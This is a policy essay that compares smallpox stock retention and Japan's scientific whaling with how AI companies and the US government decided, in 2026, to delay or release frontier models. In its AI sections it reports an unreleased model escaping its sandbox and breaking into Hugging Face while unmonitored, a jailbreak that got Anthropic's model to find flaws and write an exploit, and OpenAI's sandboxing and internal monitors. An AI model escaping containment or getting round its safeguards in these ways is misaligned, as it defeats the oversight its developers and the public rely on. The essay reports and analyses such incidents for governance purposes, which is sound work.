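NIH agreed in December 2022 to define "immediate notification" within 90 days of the audit's publication. The 2026 policy addresses the vague wording with a 24-hour reporting deadline, and it addresses the difficulty of supervising a laboratory in China with a ban on funding research in countries of concern. However, researchers are still the first to judge whether their own results are serious enough to report.

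## Smallpox stocks and scientific whaling: exceptions that were extended and enlarged

NIAID tried to limit EcoHealth's research by naming a result that would halt it. Of two older international exceptions, one was limited by a deadline and the other by a purpose. In 1999, governments let two laboratories keep the world's last known smallpox virus for up to three more years, and both still have it. In 1946, whaling countries agreed that any government could permit its own nationals to kill whales for research. Japan used this exception to kill more than 10,000 whales in the Antarctic after a worldwide halt to commercial whaling.

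### The moving deadline for smallpox

WHO confirmed in 1980 that vaccination had wiped out smallpox. By the mid-1980s, countries had moved all known stocks of the virus to two centres, which are now at the CDC in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a state laboratory in Siberia. A WHO committee recommended in 1986 that the centres destroy the remaining stocks.

WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) describes how the first two deadlines passed. In 1990, expert advisers recommended destruction by the end of 1993, but some scientists objected. The advisers then proposed 30 June 1995, and WHO's Executive Board postponed the question. In 1996, the World Health Assembly, where all WHO's member countries vote, recommended destruction on 30 June 1999. This required a further decision by the Assembly, so the laboratories would keep the virus if members could not agree.

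WHO surveyed its 191 members in 1998. Of the 79 that replied, 74 favoured destroying the smallpox stocks, one opposed it and four were undecided. The expert advisers were more divided. Five wanted to destroy the stocks on time, two wanted to destroy them eventually after a review in five years, and two wanted to keep them.

In May 1999, the Assembly repeated that the laboratories should destroy the virus but authorised "temporary retention" until 2002 at the latest. According to WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (1999), the Assembly would review the arrangement every year, and research could proceed only with WHO's agreement and under its control. The table shows what happened next.

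| Year | What the Assembly did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Extended retention with no end date | The research would not be finished that year |
| 2007 | Ordered a major review for 2010 and put off the decision to 2011 | Members needed help to agree on a date |
| 2011 | Put off the decision for three years | Members still disagreed |
| 2014 | Set no date | Members still disagreed, and some raised the prospect of making the virus artificially |
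| 2016 | Put off the discussion to 2019 | Laboratories could now make the virus from published information |
| 2019 | Considered up to five more years of research | Advisers wanted more antiviral drugs |
| 2024 | Endorsed continued retention, with a review by 2029 | Research could help against smallpox and mpox, a related disease |

The 2002 extension mattered most because it replaced a date with a condition. Under the World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002), members would propose a new destruction date once research results "allow consensus to be reached". A country that wanted to keep the virus could therefore prevent its destruction by continuing to disagree. The United States had a new argument for keeping the virus. CBS News reported that a US health official told the Assembly that the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed how far terrorists would go.

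Many countries kept asking for a date for destroying the virus. African states proposed 30 June 2010, according to Third World Network, a campaign group. CIDRAP News' *WHO postpones smallpox virus destruction by 4 years* (2007) reported that developing countries pressed for a deadline while the United States and Russia resisted one. Medical Xpress' *WHO puts back decision on smallpox virus samples* (2011) reported that those two countries wanted to wait five years before discussing a date, and that the Assembly settled on three in 2011. About 20 countries wanted the virus destroyed at once, according to Dawn, but the European Union, Canada and China were among the supporters of the American and Russian proposal.

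The laboratories' position is now more secure than in 1999. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* page, the committee reached a consensus in favour of keeping the smallpox virus, and the Assembly endorsed that consensus in 2024. WHO's report to the 2025 Assembly described further research on vaccines, drugs and tests and gave no date for destroying the virus. WHO inspectors visited the CDC's smallpox laboratories in April and May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction.

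### How WHO approves a smallpox project

The Assembly decides whether the laboratories may keep the virus, but WHO's staff formally approve experiments one project at a time, after the advisory committee has assessed each proposal. In Hutson's *Report on work with live variola virus*, the head of the CDC's poxvirus branch explains that the committee votes every year on all work with the live virus. It looks for strong earlier results with related viruses and a reason the next step requires variola itself, such as a request from a medicines regulator.

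In late 2023, the CDC had eight approved projects: two on diagnostic tests, two on vaccines, three on treatments and one on a mouse model. One vaccine project included new work on a Moderna mRNA vaccine that had already performed well in mice and had entered a trial in people. For other vaccines, CDC researchers have mixed live smallpox virus with blood serum from vaccinated people to measure how well the antibodies block the virus.

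WHO also sets limits that apply to every project. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) states that researchers may use the live virus only in the two laboratories and only with prior permission. They may not genetically engineer it or try to produce live virus from its DNA. No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of its genome.

An annual vote gives the committee a regular chance to end a project, but many of its decisions are renewals. In 2013–14, all the live-virus proposals that its scientific subcommittee approved were extensions of existing work, according to WHO. At its 2021 meeting, the committee recommended continuing the projects it had already approved and accepted one amendment (WHO, 2022). The two laboratories would also now have permanent representatives on the committee (WHO, 2022). These representatives have useful knowledge, but they also have an interest in the research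 continuing.

The programme has not shrunk much either. The committee assessed 10 continuing projects in 2018 and 12 new and continuing ones in 2023. The People's Health Movement, an international network of health campaigners, had expected the number to fall towards zero after a 2011 review found the research nearly complete. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, the group complained that the number was rising instead.

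### Did the permitted purposes grow?

The rules on some kinds of research became stricter. In 1999, the Assembly allowed work on antiviral drugs and better vaccines, and high-priority studies of the virus's genes and how it causes disease. The advisory committee later recommended letting researchers insert a fluorescent marker gene into the virus to help test drugs (Miller, *7 recommendations on smallpox*). After protests from campaigners and member countries, WHO's director-general reversed the committee's approval of genetic engineering. The Assembly banned such experiments in 2007 (Lim, 2007, *WHA agrees on "major review" of smallpox virus research*).

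Basic research also became rarer. In *Are We There Yet?*, Damon, Damaso and McFadden (2014) wrote that WHO had come to approve almost only applied work on drugs, vaccines and tests. They regretted this because scientists still did not know why smallpox infects only humans.

Other purposes were broadened. The 2007 resolution expressly covered diagnostic tests, which the 1999 decision had not listed, and by 2024 the purposes included preventing and treating mpox. The advisory committee also kept finding more work to do within the original purposes. After the US regulator approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, in 2018, most of the committee wanted a second drug that worked differently. The regulator approved one, brincidofovir, in 2021, and the committee noted that the programme was meeting its objectives.

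By 2023, the committee wanted more drugs. WHO explained in a January 2024 report that safety problems might limit the use of brincidofovir and that some mpox patients had developed resistance to tecovirimat. The committee's view of vaccines had changed too. In 2018, a majority saw no need for live virus beyond the vaccine studies already approved, but by 2023 the CDC had permission for the mRNA work.

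These were reasonable responses to new evidence, since the mpox outbreak that began in 2022 had tested the drugs and vaccines on a scale no trial could match. But they made the programme very hard to finish. Even a successful drug led to more work, as when the US regulator approved tecovirimat and then asked for tests against more strains of smallpox. By late 2023, the CDC had tested eight of the 12 known variants of the protein that the drug targets, and the drug worked against all eight.

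### The case for keeping the virus

Smallpox could return through an attack, a forgotten sample or a laboratory that builds the virus from its genetic sequence. Few young people have any immunity because routine vaccination ended decades ago. Supporters of keeping the virus stocks argue that countries need effective drugs, vaccines and tests, and that researchers can confirm these work only by testing them against the real virus.

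Hutson gives two examples of what researchers can miss when they use substitutes for smallpox virus. A portable smallpox test detected the virus's DNA but failed to detect whole virus because it could not extract the DNA properly. Adding a buffer solution solved the problem. In the other example, a company choosing antibodies for a treatment got conflicting results from animal tests with related viruses. Tests with live smallpox virus showed that one antibody worked poorly, which helped the company choose the final pair.

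Destroying the official stocks would not guarantee that the virus was gone. In 2014, workers at a US facility found 16 old vials labelled as smallpox or suspected of containing it, and six held live virus. After analysis, the laboratory destroyed them in front of WHO staff and other witnesses.

Delay was also attractive in the 1990s because nobody could have re-created the virus after destroying it, whereas the Assembly could keep the stocks for a few years and still destroy them later. Supporters of delay could make the same argument at every later meeting.

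### The case for destroying it

The strongest concern is an escape from one of the two laboratories. The members of the 1999 expert committee who favoured destruction accepted that the virus might yield useful findings but worried more about its release. WHO's inspectors have repeatedly judged the stocks secure, but even a small yearly risk adds up. People outside the United States and Russia share that risk with little say in it.

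Critics also argue that researchers can do most of the research without live smallpox, by using killed virus, fragments of DNA and related viruses. Damon, who worked at the CDC, and her co-authors wanted research with the live virus to continue. But they acknowledged that much of the progress had come from work with related viruses, and that by 2014 most expert reviewers leaned towards ending work with the live virus.

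The benefits for mpox support keeping the smallpox stocks less than they first appear to. During the mpox outbreak, Americans had received about 1.3 million doses of JYNNEOS, a newer smallpox vaccine, by September 2023. The vaccine contains a weakened relative of the smallpox virus. The trial that Hutson describes mainly measured how well antibodies blocked another relative, and the test with live smallpox was secondary.

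The People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* argues that destroying the smallpox stocks earlier would have prevented the risk of synthetic smallpox, because nobody had yet sequenced the virus in 1996. But scientists had published the full genome of one strain by 1994. Researchers later built horsepox, a related virus, from scratch and reported the work to WHO's committee in 2016.

The possibility of synthesizing smallpox virus weakens the arguments both for destroying the stocks and for keeping them. Destroying them can no longer ensure that nobody will ever have the virus, and governments could remake it if scientists needed it in an emergency. Remaking it would take time, however, and WHO currently forbids it.

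### Scientific whaling and Japan's growing samples

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling created a commission to set limits on whaling. Article VIII allows any member government to issue a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and other conditions, and the commission's limits do not apply. The article requires whalers to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so selling the meat does not by itself break the rules.

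A government must report its permits to the commission and, under later rules, submit proposed permits to the commission's Scientific Committee before issuing them. The committee can criticise a proposal but cannot reject it. This arrangement goes further than self-referral, because the government that wants the research also makes the final decision.

The exception became much more important in 1982, when the commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan objected, then withdrew its objection. In 1987, it began an Antarctic research programme called JARPA, which studied the numbers, ages and breeding of minke whales. A second programme, JARPA II, replaced it in 2005 and added fin and humpback whales. Japan issued permits for one season at a time to a Japanese body, the Institute of Cetacean Research, but JARPA II had no planned end.

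| Programme and seasons | Yearly target | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|
| JARPA, 1987–88 to 1994–95 | 300 minke | 241 to 330 minke |
| JARPA, 1995–96 to 2004–05 | 400 minke | 389 to 440 minke |
| JARPA II, 2005–06 and 2006–07 | 850 minke and 10 fin | 853 minke and 10 fin, then 505 minke and 3 fin |
| JARPA II, 2007–08 to 2013–14 | 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback | 103 to 679 minke, up to 2 fin and no humpback |

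The minke target, which allowed a margin of 10% either way, nearly tripled over the two programmes. The catch fell far short of it after 2006, partly because of a fire on the factory ship and harassment by anti-whaling activists. Japan suspended the humpback catch after the commission's chair asked it to.

Japan argued that it needed to kill whales to learn their age from their earwax, examine their stomachs and study their reproductive organs. It also said it needed large samples to detect small changes over time. Critics suspected that the programme existed mainly to keep the whaling fleet working and supply meat.

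### How the Court tested the permits

Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in 2010, and New Zealand joined the case. Both sides agreed that Article VIII let each government decide whether to issue a permit, but they disagreed about how far a court could examine that decision. In its judgment of 31 March 2014, *Whaling in the Antarctic*, the Court ruled that a programme's scientific purpose "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

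The Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives, without trying to define science or decide whether Japan had a hidden motive. It looked at why Japan used lethal methods, how it chose its sample sizes, how those sizes compared with the actual catch, how long the work would last, what the work had produced and how far Japan coordinated it with other research.

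The Court accepted that JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research and that killing whales was not unreasonable in itself. But Japan could not show that it had properly studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. It had also launched the larger programme before the Scientific Committee finished reviewing the first one.

The sample sizes were harder to defend. Japan based its minke sample on detecting changes over six years, but its fin and humpback samples on detecting them over 12. Detecting the same trend in a shorter period requires more whales each year, and Japan did not adequately explain why it needed the shorter period for minkes. By its own calculations, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year were too few to meet the programme's aims.

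The actual catches also weakened Japan's case. Japan had justified the larger programme partly by the need to study competition between whale species, but it caught almost nothing except minkes and did not change its aims. It also argued that the smaller catches still gave useful results, which suggested that it had never needed 850 minkes. By the time of the hearings, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, based on data from nine of those whales.

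The Court decided by 12 votes to 4 that the permits did not fall within Article VIII. It ordered Japan to revoke any existing permits for JARPA II and to grant no more under that programme. In dissent, Judge Owada argued that the convention left the scientific judgement to the government and that the Court should have asked only whether Japan had acted in good faith. His approach would have made a permit very difficult to challenge, because a government can sincerely believe in a badly designed study.

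### What Japan did next

Japan accepted the judgment and killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. But the Court had banned only one scientific whaling programme, and it expected Japan to take account of its reasoning in any future permits. Japan proposed a new 12-year programme, NEWREP-A, with a target of 333 minke whales a year. An expert panel appointed through the commission concluded in 2015 that the proposal had not demonstrated the need to kill them.

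In October 2015, Japan excluded disputes about living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, which made another whaling case against it much harder to bring. Its fleet sailed two months later, under a plan with a smaller sample and a more explicit design, as the Court's reasoning required. Japan took 333 minke whales in each of the next four seasons, far fewer than the old target of 850 but more than the 251 it had caught in the last season before the judgment.

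Japan's main aim was to resume commercial whaling. In September 2018, the commission voted 41 to 27 against its proposal to allow some. Japan announced its departure that December and left on 30 June 2019. It began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day and stopped whaling in the Antarctic. It no longer needed Article VIII's exception for scientific whaling because it had left the convention.

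### Deadlock and self-authorisation

In both cases, the countries that held the permission could outlast a majority that wanted to end it. The Assembly's 1996 plan required another vote before the laboratories destroyed the virus, so each failure to agree extended the permission. If retention had instead ended unless members voted to renew it, the United States and Russia would have had to win that vote. They might still have kept the virus after losing, since it was in their own laboratories and WHO had no way to seize it.

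The smallpox exception lasted far longer than planned, but outsiders kept some control over the experiments. The laboratories had to persuade a WHO committee that each project needed the live virus, and member countries stopped genetic engineering of the virus even though they could not agree on destroying the stocks. Japan, by contrast, decided both the purpose of its whaling and the size of its catch. It more than doubled its target despite the Scientific Committee's criticism, and it needed no one else's consent to do so.

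The Court provided an outside check only after Japan had killed almost 3,900 minke whales under JARPA II. Its test worked because Japan had published its aims and sample sizes, which the judges could compare with the catch. The Assembly never set such a specific test for smallpox. It named the kinds of research it wanted but didn't say how many drugs or vaccines would be enough, so neither side could prove that the work was finished.

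## AI companies' own decisions to train, delay and release

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to train or release a frontier model, much as Japan issued its own whaling permits. The leading companies have published safety frameworks that explain how they will decide. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training runs and models. By then, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause when its safeguards fell behind.

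### How a company authorises itself

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the basic scheme, in which a company names in advance the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and commits to specific safeguards for each. The company then tests its models for these capabilities and prepares to pause development or release if the safeguards are not ready.

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The April 2025 version has two main thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

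OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, who also run the business that sells the models, decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. They can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

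OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes precautions at three stages. During research, the company confines models to isolated computing environments, or sandboxes. For internal deployment, it tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend (alignment) and monitors the model closely. For release, it adds protection against misuse by customers.

OpenAI also wants a decision point within training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining and rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI regards full safety cases as a long-term aim, because new capabilities make AI harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear plants.

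### OpenAI and the Astra models

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. The next day, it announced that it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger, which is a more cautious test than the "reasonably anticipated" standard in the 2017 gain-of-function rules.

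Another unreleased OpenAI model had already caused harm during testing, when it escaped from its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a weakness of self-referral, since a company that misjudges a model may also leave it out of the checks that would reveal the mistake.

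OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced further delays. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company was still holding back its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment.

OpenAI also introduced something close to a stop condition. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they alert staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

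This rule is better designed than the one in the EcoHealth grant, because work stops when there is doubt and the rule does not rely on the laboratory to volunteer the result. It also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. But OpenAI's own staff still decide whether an alarm is false.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical. By 11 September, about five weeks after the first warning, OpenAI had launched it as GPT-6 Astra, and *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that day that heavy use was straining the company's computers. The rating allowed release with stronger safeguards, and OpenAI decided when they were strong enough.

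On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the company needed to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

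### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January.

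Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

A third restriction applies to internal deployment. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

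The delays may slow AI progress very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic has not stopped its other research, so much of its progress can continue before pretraining starts.

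The 14-day wait could matter more. The group estimates that if Anthropic applied it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures do not independently support Lifland's, since both depend on the same model of AI progress. They also do not account for the main purpose of the pretraining delay. Six weeks could be valuable if Anthropic uses them to make its weights much harder to steal.

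Some critics wanted Anthropic to slow down far more than it had offered to. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared AI companies to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He thinks Anthropic needs to stop but is offering only to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour.

In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader suggested that the delay may not have been a real sacrifice, because Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to that of employees, and they may be able to check whether the pause was real. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause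 on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

### How the promises to pause changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

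Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called it the most significant update so far. Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the company had basically replaced firm barriers to release with arguments that it itself found reasonable.

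Anthropic had several reasons, according to Mowshowitz. The policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, governments had acted slowly, and the company saw little point in stopping while its rivals continued. It did think the policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks and had influenced state laws.

The original promise was weaker than many people believed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression. A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

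The other companies' frameworks also contain conditions about rivals:

| Framework | Change | Effect on pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped the general promise to pause training when safeguards fall behind | Looser, and dependent on Anthropic's position in the race |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Looser if a rival takes more risk |
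| OpenAI, August 2026 | Required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and wider monitoring | Tighter in practice, with a revised framework to follow |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Warned that its use of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Dependent on rivals |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Extended safety-case reviews to some large internal deployments | Tighter before release |

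OpenAI decided to revise its Preparedness Framework because the old version no longer suited its models or the risks of developing them internally. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal duties such as those under the EU's AI Act. The Preparedness Framework can include commitments that go beyond the law, and OpenAI can change those itself.

Anthropic has revised its policy often. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions after 3.0, the latest of which took effect on 8 July. In a UK challenge trial, any substantial revision would need an ethics committee's approval.

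A company that loosens its policy does not always act less cautiously. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it delayed pretraining. In October, it also announced plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But outsiders cannot rely on a voluntary delay as they could on a rule, because the company can decide differently next time.

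### Does a self-issued permit count?

Critics mainly object that a permit has to come from someone else. A company that authorises itself chooses the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the thresholds. Even where the law requires it to publish a framework, the company writes most of it. It also has a financial interest in the decision, as EcoHealth did when it judged its own results.

Competition also discourages delay. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that each company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers and its rivals copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's participation also speeds up the race to superintelligence, and that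 even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

The companies can reply that they do hold models back, and the Astra and Anthropic delays support that claim. Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

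One of StanislavKrym's commenters gave a numerical argument against stopping alone. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company leads development, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping would then double the chance of a bad outcome from 20% to 40%. The argument is valid if the figures are right. But every company can believe it is the careful one, and another commenter suspected that Amodei would put the risk much lower with himself in charge. The comparison also omits the possibility that all companies slow down together.

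OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui. OpenAI later proposed common capability thresholds, which developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The proposal did not specify the first threshold or how a company would prove it was ready, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

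The companies' other defence is that they have no public authority to apply to. The US government has made occasional requests, such as asking OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). But in their statement, the employees asked for a more systematic approach, in which the US would support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research.

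Amodei wants the government to be able to use a defined administrative process to block releases, internal deployments and training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects such decisions to be contentious because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. He still supports giving the government this power because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

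## Government clearance of AI models before release

In June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force two frontier models off the market. It followed nothing like the defined process that Amodei wants. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of a new model because the White House asked it to. The administration has since added a voluntary 30-day review, whose rules it has not published, and an accord under which six companies will hire outside auditors.

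### Mythos and the June order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from the public because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were also in talks with government agencies about who should have access to their newest cyber models.

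The White House then drafted an order on advanced AI. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could ask whether a model would qualify, give officials early access to it and help choose trusted partners. Mondaq pointed out that the order contains no criteria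 for choosing those partners.

The section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only what officials can do on the basis of that section. Another clause preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws, including export laws.

### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

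On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

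Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. It led Fable to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. The government tried but failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the models voluntarily, according to Capacity.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering defensive work, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

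Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses the two legal powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate export rule lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will be diverted to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

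Lutnick's use of these powers was new in several ways:

- Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had taken the view that using software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.
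- The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national in the world.

The law firm Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it went beyond the government's legal authority.

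Anthropic also disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. If so, the order did little to keep this capability from attackers. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. The administration maintained that the company had not taken Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

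The dispute was hard to settle because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to discover. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scoring system.

### How Commerce lifted the controls

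Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, but he kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed off the market.

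He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests than before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

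In his letter, Lutnick based the decision on a new assessment of diversion risk and on three commitments from Anthropic, according to Baran and to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The company agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

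Commerce had restricted two models, but the settlement also covered future ones. Anthropic promised the government early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also offered computing power for government tests and staff to work alongside the evaluators.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the June order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Commerce Department therefore acted largely on its own judgment when it imposed a licence requirement that shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users, and when it lifted the requirement 18 days later.

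### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House's cybersecurity and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave access to about 20 partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access customer by customer (Quartz, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It complied because it thought this was the surest way to reach a wider release within weeks.

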